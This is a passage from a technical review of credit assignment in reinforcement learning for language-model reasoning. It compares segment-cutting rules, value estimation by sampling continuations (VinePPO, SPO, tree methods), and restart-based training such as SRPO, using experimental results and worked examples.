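All three rules locate the loss, but they spread it over different tokens. With line breaks, the correct beginning "72 − 50 =" gets the same penalty as the wrong result. The cut-point rule puts that beginning in the first segment, where it gets a little credit, but the third line then shares the penalty for the slip. The six-token rule did reasonably well here by luck. Nine-token segments would have made the slip the first token of the second segment, much as the cut-point rule does, and would have needed one boundary instead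 of two.

Guo and colleagues give a real example in which a model calculates the total value of 24 maples and 600 pines. The model mistakenly multiplies the price of a maple by 600, and the token probability drops at the digit 6. In the next line, it mistakenly multiplies the price of a pine by 24, but no token in that line has a probability below 0.9 because the model had already swapped the two numbers. Sampling before and after this second line would have found almost no change in expected reward.

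### The early experiments with MA-RLHF

Chai and colleagues published MA-RLHF in 2024 and tested it mostly on short texts. They trained Google's Gemma models with 2, 7 and 27 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They also trained the two smaller models on dialogue and question answering. The reward came from a network trained on human preferences between pairs of texts (a reward model), not from checking a final answer. The baseline was PPO with token-level actions. MA-RLHF used five-token segments by default for these tasks. The preferred summaries in the data averaged 35 tokens, so a typical summary had about seven segments.

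| Task | Parameters | Reward, PPO | Reward, segments | Segments preferred by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2 billion | 0.84 | 1.41 | 78% |
| Summaries | 7 billion | 1.90 | 2.47 | 86% |
| Dialogue | 2 billion | 1.31 | 1.55 | 58% |
| Dialogue | 7 billion | 1.05 | 1.24 | 72% |
| Question answering | 7 billion | −0.61 | −0.56 | 64% |

Scores are comparable only within a row. On summaries, human judges preferred the segment-trained model in 74% of comparisons at 2 billion parameters and 69% at 7 billion. On dialogue, they preferred it in 52% and 56%, which is indistinguishable from chance with 50 examples per comparison. The 27-billion-parameter model also scored higher with segments on summaries. With segments, the smallest model needed 1,700 updates to reach the reward that PPO reached after 3,700. On APPS, a set of programming problems, segment training raised the share that a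 7-billion-parameter model solved at the first attempt from 6.98% to 9.48%.

Using segments mattered much more than the rule for choosing where to cut. On summarization with the smallest model, the reward was about 1.40 with five-token segments, 1.37 with parsing and 1.27 with perplexity, compared with 0.84 for PPO without segments. Fixed and random lengths earned the highest rewards on this task. GPT-4 rated random lengths highest for relevance, coherence and consistency, while the perplexity rule improved fluency. Parsing scored higher on dialogue, 1.64 to 1.55, and on programming, 5.56% to 5.45%, though the programming difference is only five or six problems out of 5,000.

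Chai and colleagues then varied the segment length, using 3, 5 and 10 tokens and the whole output as a single action. Every length beat token-level PPO. Ten tokens gave the highest reward on dialogue, and the whole output gave the highest reward on summaries. The summary result is weak evidence against segments, because a 35-token summary is too short to divide much and a higher reward did not mean a better summary. GPT-4 judged the five-token summaries to have the best balance of qualities. In the paper's sample outputs, the whole-output model summarizes a post about an overweight cat in a long run-on sentence that repeats nearly every detail.

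The sweep is also confounded, because lengthening the segments has much the same effect as raising $\lambda$. All runs used $\lambda = 0.95$, with one factor of $\lambda$ per action. In a 35-token summary, the first token therefore gets about 17% of a change in forecast at the last token under ordinary PPO, about 74% with seven segments, and all of it with one. Longer segments also made the critic's forecasts less noisy, because Chai and colleagues used the average forecast over a segment's tokens as the segment's value. Some of the improvement might have been possible without segments.

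### Testing the cut-point rule

SPO's experiments are more directly relevant to reasoning because the reward checks the final answer and the values come from sampled continuations. Guo and colleagues also varied the number of cut-points per segment on GSM8K, and found that two worked slightly better than five, while 100 worked much worse.

The run with an interval of 100 effectively treated each output as one action, so its poor result shows the harm of not splitting outputs rather than of using long segments. In the same set of experiments, Guo and colleagues compared cut-points with fixed counts, using three equal segments per output, and report that this took more sampling than cutting every five cut-points. At an interval of five, the average output therefore had fewer than three segments and fewer than about 15 cut-points, so hardly any output can have reached 100. These few segments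 were nevertheless enough at an interval of five.

Cut-points also gave higher accuracy than line breaks and fixed counts, despite having the smallest sampling budget of the three. With a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, SPO only matched the accuracy of VinePPO, an earlier method that samples continuations at line breaks, but it needed less computation because it used far fewer segments. Guo and colleagues began that run with ten cut-points per segment and later switched to five. Accuracy kept rising after the switch, but it might have risen without it.

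*GRPO-VPS* likewise reports that evenly spread, entropy-based cuts work better than cuts after a fixed number of tokens. For long outputs, however, Guo and colleagues returned to fixed counts, using segments of 600 tokens. A segment that long almost always contains some uncertain tokens, so placing the cuts carefully helps less. Equal lengths also suited the tree of continuations described in the next section.

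### Do segments have to make sense?

Most of the evidence suggests that segments need not be coherent steps when values are estimated by sampling, although many papers assume they should be. In SPO, cut-points that fall in the middle of a calculation worked better than line breaks. In MA-RLHF, cutting every five tokens regardless of content did about as well as cutting at grammatical phrases, except that parsing had a small advantage on dialogue and code. This is plausible because sampling can restart from any token. Placing boundaries close to changes in value does help.

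Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Visual Representation and Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* that cutting by sentence or token breaks up the meaning and makes credit noisy. They trained a model that reads images and text, and tested it on two sets of visual mathematics problems. Cutting by paragraph gave an average accuracy of 38.4%, compared with 37.1% for ordinary GRPO, which doesn't cut the output. Cutting by sentence (36.9%) or token (36.4%) was slightly less accurate than ordinary GRPO.

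But their method multiplies GRPO's single advantage for the output by a weight for each segment, and never estimates the value at a boundary. The weight depends on how closely, inside the network, the segment's tokens match the important regions of the image. A paragraph's weight is steadier than a sentence's because it averages over more tokens. The experiment is good evidence about how to average that signal, but provides little evidence about where to sample continuations.

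Coherent segments are also easier for a judge to grade. It can mark "72 − 50 = 32" as wrong, but "32 / 32 ÷ 2 = 16", the middle segment under the cut-point rule, is hard to grade because its first number belongs to a calculation in the previous segment. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) uses a second model to score each segment. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 58.7% with fixed token windows and 61.3% with cuts at line breaks and discourse words within a set range of lengths. That exam had 30 problems, so the gap is less than one problem. Asking a language model to find the semantic boundaries gave 61.6%, but training took 35 hours instead of 19.

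Samanta and colleagues want coherent steps so that the model can restart a failed solution from just before its first mistake. Their method asks the model which thought was the first to go wrong, then samples new attempts from the point before it. They object that boundaries imposed afterwards can leave incomplete segments, whereas a thought the model has marked off itself is complete. Complete thoughts make it easier for the model to name the faulty step, but the restart doesn't need them as long as the program feeds back exactly the same tokens. In their experiments, new attempts succeeded nearly twice as often when the retained text contained no error. This shows the importance of restarting before the mistake, which a boundary in the middle of a line allows equally well.

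Gao and colleagues argue that a critic's value estimates are poor in the middle of a step because the text does not yet contain enough information. If so, cutting at the ends of steps would improve a critic's estimates, though not estimates from sampling. Their own rule does not guarantee such cuts, since it cuts at uncertain tokens wherever they occur.

### Recognizing bad cuts

Some bad cuts waste samples. If the value is the same at two neighbouring boundaries, the segment between them gets no credit, and the continuations sampled at one of the boundaries added nothing. The line about the pine trees is an example. A developer can track the share of segments with an advantage near zero, after excluding problems that the model always or never solves, since the value doesn't change in those problems wherever the cuts are made.

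Segments that contain several decisions are harder to notice, because their advantages look normal. In the geometry problem of the previous section, drawing a helpful line earned +0.40 and misreading an angle earned −0.65. If one segment contains both, the value falls from 0.45 to 0.20 and the segment's advantage is −0.25, so training discourages the helpful line. Guo and colleagues point out that splitting at line breaks distributes cut-points unevenly across segments, which makes such mixtures more likely. Counting the cut-points in each segment is a quick way to spot possible mixtures. A more reliable test is to split a sample of segments in the middle and measure how often the two halves have advantages of opposite sign.

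The number of segments can also change as training changes the text being cut. Guo and colleagues saw the number of distinct answers fall steadily during GRPO training on GSM8K, a sign that the model was concentrating probability on fewer outputs. As that happens, fewer tokens have a probability below a fixed threshold of 0.9, so there are fewer cut-points. With an interval of five, a solution with 14 cut-points has three segments, but if only four cut-points remain, the whole solution becomes one segment and the method becomes outcome-only training without any visible failure.

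Other rules respond differently as the model and its outputs change. Gao and colleagues cut at a fixed share of tokens, choosing those with the highest entropy. This keeps the number of cuts in proportion to length, but in a very confident model many cuts will fall at tokens the model was hardly unsure about. *SHAPE* fixes the number of segments, so they get longer as outputs do. If each segment has a fixed number of tokens, an output twice as long needs twice as many value estimates. When the model marks its own steps, the cuts depend on its habits. In the coding runs of Samanta and colleagues, solutions averaged about 17 thoughts with a cap of 20, so many probably reached the cap.

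## Estimating a segment's value by sampling continuations

Once the boundaries are in place, the most direct way to find the value at each one is to let the model finish the output several times from that point and count how often it succeeds. If $N$ continuations from boundary $b_k$ earn the rewards $R_{k,1}, \dots, R_{k,N}$, the estimates are

$$\hat V(b_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{k,j}, \qquad \hat A_k = \hat V(b_k) - \hat V(b_{k-1})$$

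For the last segment, the reward again replaces $\hat V(b_k)$. This is a form of Monte Carlo estimation, which means estimating an average from random samples. In the baker's problem, nine continuations from each boundary might give these results:

| Text so far | True value | Successes out of 9 | Estimated advantage | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.75 | 7 | | |
| … 6 × 12 = 72 | 0.80 | 7 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
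| … 72 − 50 = 32 | 0.10 | 1 | −0.67 | −0.70 |
| … 32 ÷ 2 = 16 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| … Answer: 16 | 0 (the reward) | | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The estimates locate the subtraction error easily, but they miss the small credit for the first line.

### Unbiased but noisy

The value of a state is the expected reward of a continuation from it, so the average reward of $N$ sampled continuations is an unbiased estimate of that value for any $N$. The difference between two such averages is likewise an unbiased estimate of the difference in value. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) replace PPO's critic with this estimate and note that the policy gradient stays unbiased even with one continuation per boundary. The idea comes from the "vine" variant of TRPO (2015), which requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. Text generation meets this requirement, though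 few other environments do.

The continuations have to come from the current model, with the same sampling settings and length limit as the original output. Zhang adds that feeding text back into the model does not restore the exact internal state in which the model first wrote it, which can add noise. Repeating nominally identical branches measures that noise.

Ordinary sampling noise is a bigger problem. With rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation of one estimate is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/N}$, and the variances of two neighbouring estimates add up in their difference. The noise is worst at a value of 0.5:

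| Continuations per boundary | Standard deviation of one value | Standard deviation of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Suppose the value is 0.5 both before and after a line, so the line's true advantage is zero. With nine continuations at each boundary, the estimated advantage is zero only 19% of the time, and 48% of the time it is at least 0.22 above or below zero. The first line of the baker's solution, which has an advantage of +0.05, would get a negative estimate about three times in ten. Estimating an advantage of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.025 can take 800 continuations at each boundary.

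This noise averages out over many outputs, so training can tolerate it if it is smaller than the noise it replaces. Near a value of 0.5, outcome-only credit has a standard deviation of about 0.5, since the reward is either 0 or 1. Sampling nine continuations per boundary halves that standard deviation, sampling two leaves it unchanged, and sampling only one increases it.

An error in the estimate at one boundary shifts credit between the segments on either side, so noise can make ordinary steps look important. Kazemnejad and colleagues show a solution in which the model has to write $\frac{4+3c}{7}+2$ as a single fraction. One step gets a credit of −0.3 and the next gets +0.4, although neither contains a mistake or an insight. The chance of success may really have dipped and recovered, but one low estimate between the two steps would produce the same pattern.

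### VinePPO against PPO and GRPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO with two models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, on MATH and GSM8K. They first fine-tuned each model on worked solutions from the training set. They then trained with every method on 64 outputs per problem, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per output. VinePPO sampled nine continuations at each boundary and used them only to measure value, not as training examples. Kazemnejad and colleagues split GSM8K outputs at line breaks. On MATH, they also split at punctuation, kept formulas whole where possible, and tried to split steps longer than 100 characters at an equals sign.

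VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in all four combinations of model and dataset, ahead of PPO, GRPO and three other methods that give a whole output the same credit. Its lead was larger on MATH, the harder dataset. At the same training accuracy, VinePPO also had higher test accuracy.

Sampling made each training step slower. On MATH, a VinePPO step took 380 seconds with the smaller model, compared with 80 for PPO, and 583 seconds with the larger model, compared with 312. However, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a ninth of the steps with the smaller model and about a third with the larger. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that it reached that accuracy in 3.0 times less time with the smaller model and 1.51 times less with the larger. The step times and step counts fit the figure for the larger model, but they imply a factor of only about 1.9 for the smaller one, unless steps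 were much faster early in training. VinePPO also needs no critic, which the researchers say would take 112 gigabytes of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model.

In runs with the smaller model, accuracy rose as the number of continuations, $N$, increased from 1 to 3 to 9. On MATH, the runs with larger $N$ also reached a given accuracy sooner, even though each step took longer. Small values of $N$ still worked reasonably well.

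The comparison between PPO and VinePPO changed both the accuracy of the values and how credit was calculated from them, although Kazemnejad and colleagues describe the source of the values as the only difference. Their PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, the best setting in a search between 0.95 and 1, so each token's credit was the final reward minus the critic's forecast. VinePPO credits each step with the change in value across that step, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$. The effects of the two changes are hard to separate, since a poor critic is a good reason to prefer a high $\lambda$.

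The other reservation is that the experiment gave GRPO less compute than VinePPO. All methods trained on the same number of outputs, but VinePPO generated many more tokens to estimate their value. GRPO could have used that extra compute for larger groups.

### How accurate the critic was

To find out why VinePPO did better, Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the critic's accuracy. They sampled 256 continuations at each step of solutions to MATH problems and treated the averages as the true values. These averages have a standard deviation of at most 0.03. The results below are for DeepSeekMath 7B.

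The critic was strongly biased and often gave high values to states from which the model almost never succeeded. A prediction counted as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the true value. By this measure, the critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%, while VinePPO's was between 70% and 90% throughout training, which is surprisingly high for estimates based on nine samples. If the true value is 0.5, no average of nine rewards can count as correct, because the nearest possible results are 0.44 and 0.56. Most states must therefore have had values close to 0 or 1, where sampling is much more precise.

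In the next test, which was closer to what credit assignment requires, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from one state and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training it did so about one time in five, the rate expected from random choice, and it improved only slightly. VinePPO's estimates usually identified the best step.

However, this critic was well trained by the usual measure, explaining between 70% and 90% of the variance in its targets. The two findings are compatible if the critic had mostly learned which problems were hard. Knowing a problem's difficulty explains much of the variation in value across a dataset, but it does not help compare five continuations of the same solution.

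The critic's errors also grew toward the end of a solution, while the sampled estimates' errors shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic relied on memorization for early steps, which resemble its training data, and generalized poorly to later steps, which vary more. Late steps are easier to estimate by sampling because the outcome is nearly settled by then. These results concern critics trained on short solutions. A later section covers newer critics.

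The same measurements showed that most steps barely change the chance of success. In one solution, the model finds the vertex of the parabola $y = -3x^2 - 30x - 81$ in eight steps. The two steps that complete the square raise the estimated chance of success by 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six don't change it. In another, the model is given $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$ and has to find $g(4)$. The step where it sets out to compute $f(4)$, instead of the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$, lowers the estimate by 0.6. No other step in that solution changes the estimate. VinePPO therefore sampled many of its continuations to evaluate steps that barely affected the chance of success.

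### What the continuations cost

Take an output of $L$ tokens with $K$ equal segments. A continuation from the prompt has about $L$ tokens, one from the next boundary has $L - L/K$, and one from the last boundary before the end has only $L/K$. With $N$ continuations from each of these $K$ boundaries, the total is

$$N \cdot L \cdot \frac{K+1}{2}$$

extra tokens per output. Guo and colleagues cite an average of about eight steps for MATH solutions. At nine continuations per boundary, the credit for one such solution costs as many tokens as 41 more solutions. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a modern inference program generates many continuations in parallel and much of a PPO step goes to updating the networks. VinePPO's steps with the larger model took less than twice as long as PPO's.

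Long outputs need many more sampled tokens. With segments of 600 tokens, an output of 18,000 tokens has 30 segments, and estimating all their values takes about 2.5 million tokens. An output twice as long takes almost four times as many, because both the number of segment boundaries and the length of the continuations double. *TreeRL* (2025) raises this objection to VinePPO, describing the computation it needs as roughly quadratic in output length.

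Guo and colleagues reduce the computation in two ways. The "chain" version of their method, SPO, works like VinePPO but places fewer boundaries, one after every fifth cut-point (a token the model considered unlikely). With three segments instead of eight, the extra sampling falls from 41 output lengths to 18. On GSM8K with RhoMath 1.1B, this version scored 6 to 12 percentage points higher than PPO and GRPO, and it also beat VinePPO while spending less time on generation.

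Part of that gain comes from SPO's filter, which keeps only low-probability tokens in the update and also helps plain GRPO. Segment credit added 9.3 points when neither method used the filter, but only 3.1 when both did. Guo and colleagues suggest that leaving out near-certain tokens reduces overfitting, which was severe in their GRPO runs, where accuracy on the training problems kept rising while accuracy on other problems levelled off early. Some of VinePPO's improvement may come from a similar effect, since steps with zero advantage drop out of its update.

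### Training on the continuations

The chain version, like VinePPO, throws its continuations away after counting successes. For long outputs, Guo and colleagues keep them and arrange them in a tree. The model writes six different first segments for a problem, continues each with six different second segments, and completes each of those in six ways, so a "6-6-6" tree has 216 complete outputs as its leaves. A leaf's value is its reward. Every other node $n$ gets the average value of its children:

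$$\hat V(n) = \frac{1}{|\mathrm{Ch}(n)|}\sum_{n' \in \mathrm{Ch}(n)} \hat V(n')$$

The advantage of a segment compares it with its siblings, the segments that start from the same text:

$$\hat A(n) = \hat V(n) - \underset{n' \in \mathrm{Sib}(n)}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \hat V(n')$$

If the group of siblings includes the segment itself, as in the paper's pseudocode, this average is also the estimated value of the parent. The formula is then the usual one, the value after the segment minus the value before it. As in GRPO, the segment's own result counts toward the baseline, which reduces its credit by a sixth on average in a tree with six branches. This reduction is the same for all siblings, so it does not change which of them training favours.

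Every node with a nonzero advantage becomes a training example. For solutions of 200 tokens, the chain version with eight outputs, three segments per output and nine continuations per boundary takes about 30,400 tokens and gives credit to 24 segments. A 6-6-6 tree with first and second segments of 30 tokens each takes 31,500 tokens and gives credit to as many as 258 segments. But all 258 belong to one problem, and training on them together could make the model overfit to it. Guo and colleagues therefore spread each tree over eight rounds of training, with at most 32 outputs per problem in each round. As a result, some updates use text from a slightly older version of the model.

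The precision of a segment's credit depends on its level in the tree. A first segment has 36 leaves below it, a second segment has six, and a final segment has only its own reward. Guo and colleagues consider this distribution sensible because more is still undecided early in the text. But the 36 leaves are less informative than 36 independent continuations because they share six second segments. If those second segments determine the outcome, a first segment effectively has six samples.

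Final segments can also be very long. In the GSM8K runs, the tree divided only the first 60 tokens and left the rest as one segment. In the longer MATH runs, it divided the first 1,200 tokens and left a final segment of up to about 2,900. Credit within that segment is as uniform as in GRPO, although it comes from comparing outputs that share the same beginning.

The tree version ranked second on GSM8K, behind the chain version. Trees with four, six or eight branches per node performed about equally well for the same training time. The smaller trees learned faster at first, probably because they covered more problems, but the larger trees overtook them later.

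A tree saves more tokens when its outputs share more text. If the first two segments have $m$ tokens each and a full output has $L$ tokens, a 6-6-6 tree generates $6m + 36m + 216(L - 2m)$ tokens, compared with $216L$ for 216 separate outputs.

| Output length | Early segments | 216 separate outputs | 6-6-6 tree | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 43,200 | 31,500 | 27% |
| 2,000 | 30 | 432,000 | 420,300 | 3% |
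| 2,000 | 600 | 432,000 | 198,000 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 600 | 2,160,000 | 1,926,000 | 11% |

Short early segments save almost nothing on long outputs, because nearly all the text comes after the last branching point. Keeping the saving at 10,000 tokens requires longer segments or more levels, and each added level multiplies the number of leaves by six.

### Shorter answers or better mathematics?

For the long-output experiments, Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. They first limited outputs to a context of about 2,000 tokens (2K), then raised the limit to 4K. They tested the result on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, at three context limits.

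| Limit during the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4K | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32K | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The tree version leads GRPO by 11.6 points at the 2K limit and 7.6 at 4K, but by only 0.8 at 32K, a difference of four problems. When the limit is long enough, the untrained model does almost as well as either. Most of the gain at short limits therefore comes from finishing sooner rather than from solving problems the model couldn't solve before. In one of the paper's examples, the untrained model finds the right answer to a remainder problem and then rechecks it many times, while the trained model checks once and stops.

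Shorter answers are still useful because they take less compute to generate. Segment-level credit is a plausible cause, since a detour can go unrewarded even when the final answer is right. But only the tree run used the low-probability filter, which may explain some of its lead over the GRPO run. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the two methods tied at both 4K and 32K.

Other researchers trained the same model with GRPO on more data and at limits of 8K to 24K tokens. The resulting model, DeepScaleR, scored 87.8% on MATH500 when tested with a 32K limit, higher than the tree version. It scored only 53.8% with a 2K limit, which shows how much the training limit matters.

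### Trees with the same budget as GRPO

*TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a tree with three levels and eight branches per node, cutting every 384 tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it beat GRPO by an average of 2.9 points on four sets of mathematics problems, and its answers were 18.1% shorter. However, GRPO sampled eight outputs per problem, while a full tree of this shape has 512. The tree is smaller when solutions end early, but the comparison is still weak evidence of which method uses compute better.

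GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so sibling values of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 produce the same advantages, −1 and +1, as values of 0, 0, 1 and 1. When values are estimated by sampling, a gap of 0.02 is almost certainly noise, but the division makes it as large as a gap of 1. *TreeRPO* avoids this by dividing by $\mu(1-\mu)$ instead, where $\mu$ is the average value of the siblings, so the small gap stays small. Guo and colleagues found that their tree method did slightly better with no division.

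*TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan et al., 2026) provides a fairer test. It allows 16 outputs per problem, either as separate samples or as four trees that branch where the model is uncertain. It trains Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and tests them on ten benchmarks, mostly competition mathematics. In all 12 comparisons with GRPO or GSPO, the trees had higher average accuracy, by 0.3 to 3.1 points with a mean of 1.6. These gains are much smaller than SPO's at short limits. Answers got shorter in eight comparisons and longer in four. Both GRPO and the trees left one model, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons at length, slightly worse than before training.

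*TreeAdv* also computes credit differently, giving each token the average GRPO advantage of all outputs that contain it. This compares the value after the token with the value of the prompt, not with the value just before the token. In the baker's problem, the correct division "32 ÷ 2 = 16" would get −0.70 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because the earlier slip still lowers its credit. The method gives separate credit to a shared beginning and to what follows, but it does not isolate each segment's contribution.

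*TreeAdv* changes both the sampling and the credit. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) separates their effects by training on the same kind of tree with either uniform GRPO credit or credit from the tree. Training with uniform credit still beat most of the other methods in the paper, so the tree sampling alone helped somewhat. Credit from the tree led to more correct answers and more frequent tool use than uniform credit did.

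### Values from ordinary samples

A group of GRPO outputs already forms a tree, since outputs that begin with the same tokens share a path until they diverge. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, use this to estimate values without any extra sampling. In their method, TEMPO, the value of a piece of text is the average reward of all outputs in the group that start with it. The credit for a token adds the change in this value to the usual GRPO credit:

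$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{std}(r)}\Big[r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\Big]$$

The value changes only where outputs diverge, so all other tokens keep their GRPO credit. With six outputs per problem, TEMPO raised accuracy on MATH from GRPO's 82.4% to 87.0% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 87.6% to 91.0% with a 4-billion-parameter one. On questions from medical licensing exams, the larger model scored 79.2% with TEMPO and 76.1% with GRPO. TEMPO reached GRPO's best accuracy about 1.4 times faster in mathematics and 1.6 times faster in medicine.

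These gains are larger than one would expect from so few samples. Suppose two outputs for the baker's problem agree until one writes "Then 72 − 50 = 22" and the other writes "Next, 72 − 50 = 32". The estimated value is 0.5 before the split and 0 after "Next", because only the failed output continues from there. "Next" therefore receives the full correction of −0.5, and the wrong "32" receives nothing beyond its GRPO credit. The penalty on "Next" averages out over many groups, but the arithmetic error gets its own correction only if another output shares all the text before it. This is rare in long outputs because they diverge early.

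Tran and colleagues confirm that TEMPO behaves like GRPO when outputs share little text, and performance improved most slowly on the problems with the fewest branches. In an experiment that varied the group size from three to nine, TEMPO's lead on MATH with the smaller model was 0.5 to 2 points, compared with 4.6 in the main results. The lower range is probably the better estimate of TEMPO's advantage.

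### Spending the samples where they matter

Most steps do not change the value, so several recent methods try to branch only at promising places. The budget is easy to calculate if the branching points are random. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reasons that a continuation from a random point costs about half as much as a full output. A program that samples $M$ full outputs and adds $N$ branches to each therefore spends as much as GRPO with $G$ outputs when

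$$M\left(1 + \frac{N}{2}\right) \approx G$$

For example, sampling four outputs with two branches each takes about as much compute as sampling a group of eight. But averages over such small trees are unreliable. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore compares each output both with the others in its tree and with those in all other trees for the same prompt.

*TRACE* (2026) keeps the update rules of earlier tree methods and changes only where the tree branches. *CATPO* (2026) filters and repairs trees before training on them, which matters because a tree whose leaves all succeed or all fail gives every segment an advantage of zero.

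Guided sampling can bias the estimate. If a program prefers branches that look likely to succeed, the average reward of the leaves overstates how well the model does by itself. *TreeHCA* (2026) corrects for this by giving less weight to branches with higher selection scores. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026), when an agent reaches a state that also occurred in a successful attempt at the same task, the program branches there and inserts the action that worked. This puts the samples where a good alternative is known to exist, but the inserted action is not randomly sampled from the model's choices in that state.

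PROVER, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measures a single segment. A language model judge compares a successful attempt with failed ones and picks out the turns that may have made the difference. PROVER then samples continuations from the boundaries before and after those turns. For an agent with 28 equal turns, sampling nine continuations at every boundary would take about 130 times as much compute as the original attempt, while sampling nine at each of two boundaries would take at most 18 times as much. With models of 2 and 4 billion parameters, PROVER's average scores on three agent tasks were 9.91% and 7.12% higher than GRPO's in relative terms. PROVER also did better on average than both versions of SPO and a GRPO run with enough extra outputs to match PROVER's sampling budget.

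The judge decides only where to measure, so a poor choice of segment wastes samples but does not bias the measurement. However, PROVER adds the measured change in value to the segment's GRPO credit only if the change is positive. If the value is 0.5 both before and after a segment, sampling nine continuations from each point will still give the segment an average bonus of about 0.09, because PROVER discards the negative errors that would cancel the positive ones.

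## Restarting from the step that went wrong

Restart methods sample from a single boundary, just before the step where a failed output went wrong, rather than from every boundary. They sample several new endings from there and train the model on them. Samanta and colleagues, whose work on self-marked thoughts appears in the section on where to cut, built Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) on this idea.

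### How one restart works

For each training problem, SRPO goes through these steps:

1. The model writes solutions as a series of marked thoughts until one solution ends in a wrong answer.
2. The program sets that failed solution aside and collects four ordinary outputs, including any correct ones the model has already written.
3. The program shows the model its failed solution with the thoughts numbered and asks for the first faulty one. The prompt mentions that the final answer is wrong and forbids solving the problem again.
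4. The program deletes that thought and everything after it, and the model writes four new endings from what remains.
5. The program computes GRPO advantages separately for the four ordinary outputs and the four restarted ones.
6. The update covers every token of the ordinary outputs but only the new tokens of the restarted ones, so the shared beginning gets no gradient from the restarts.

In the baker's problem, a correct guess would identify "72 − 50 = 32" as the wrong step and keep only "6 × 12 = 72". If three of the four new endings reach the correct answer, 11, each of them gets an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. The correct first line does not receive the penalty it would have received under GRPO.

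SRPO removes the noise from everything before the restart, but within each new ending it assigns credit as uniformly as GRPO does. It also never penalizes the original error directly, because the failed solution is not in the training data. The error becomes less likely when training shifts probability from it to correct endings, or when a new ending repeats it and fails.

Separate normalization matters because the two groups start from states with different values. Suppose three of four ordinary outputs succeed but only one of four restarted ones does, because the retained text still contains an error. If the two groups were normalized together, the average would be 0.5 and each restarted failure would get an advantage of −0.5 (before division by the standard deviation), even though most outputs from that state fail. With the restarted group's own average of 0.25, each failure gets −0.25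 and the one success gets +0.75.

Samanta and colleagues also tested random restarts, which follow the same procedure except that the program picks the thought at random. Comparing the two versions shows how much finding the error helps.

Restarting an agent that works in a terminal also requires restoring any files the agent has changed. *MiRL* (2026) rebuilds the state by rerunning the agent's earlier commands in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the system. It discards the restart point if any command returns different output from the first time.

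### Why finding the error should help

Samanta and colleagues support the method with a theorem about conservative policy iteration, a 2002 algorithm that mixes a small amount of an improved policy into the current one. They call a state improvable if some next step has an advantage of at least $\tau$. Let $p$ be the fraction of improvable states among those the model visits. The theorem compares random restarts with restarts chosen by an oracle, a hypothetical test that always recognizes an improvable state.

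| Restart points | Samples sufficient for one update | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | $N_0 / (\tau^2 p^2)$ | $\tau^2 p^2 / (8HR)$ |
| Chosen by the oracle | $N_0 / \tau^2$ | $\tau^2 p / (16HR)$ |

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $R$ is the largest possible reward per step, and $N_0$ collects the factors common to both cases.

The oracle reduces the number of samples needed by strengthening the signal. If the other states offer almost no room for improvement, the average advantage available at a random state is only about $\tau p$, while at an improvable state it is at least $\tau$. The noise is about the same in both cases, and the number of samples needed grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio. With $p = 0.1$, the oracle reduces this number by a factor of 100.

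The oracle version has a larger guaranteed gain because it can safely make a larger change to the policy. It changes the policy only at improvable states, which disturbs later states less, so the change can be $1/p$ times as large. With $p = 0.1$, this would make the guaranteed gain ten times as large, but the different constants in the two formulas reduce the ratio to five.

These guarantees rest on strong assumptions, so they don't predict how well SRPO will perform. The theorem assumes an oracle that makes no mistakes and a finite set of candidate value functions that includes the true one. The sample count leaves out the states the oracle has to check and reject, about nine for each one it accepts when $p = 0.1$. The algorithm tries next steps uniformly at random, so $N_0$ grows with the number of possible steps, which is enormous for sentences. SRPO instead samples from the model, and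 its updates to the weights can change behaviour in every state. The theorem covers only a single update and does not establish where repeated updates lead.

Also, the step before an error is not always improvable in this sense. In the baker's problem, the error shows that the next line could be much worse, but the value before the subtraction is already 0.80, so no next line can raise it by more than 0.20.

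### Results on ten benchmarks and on code

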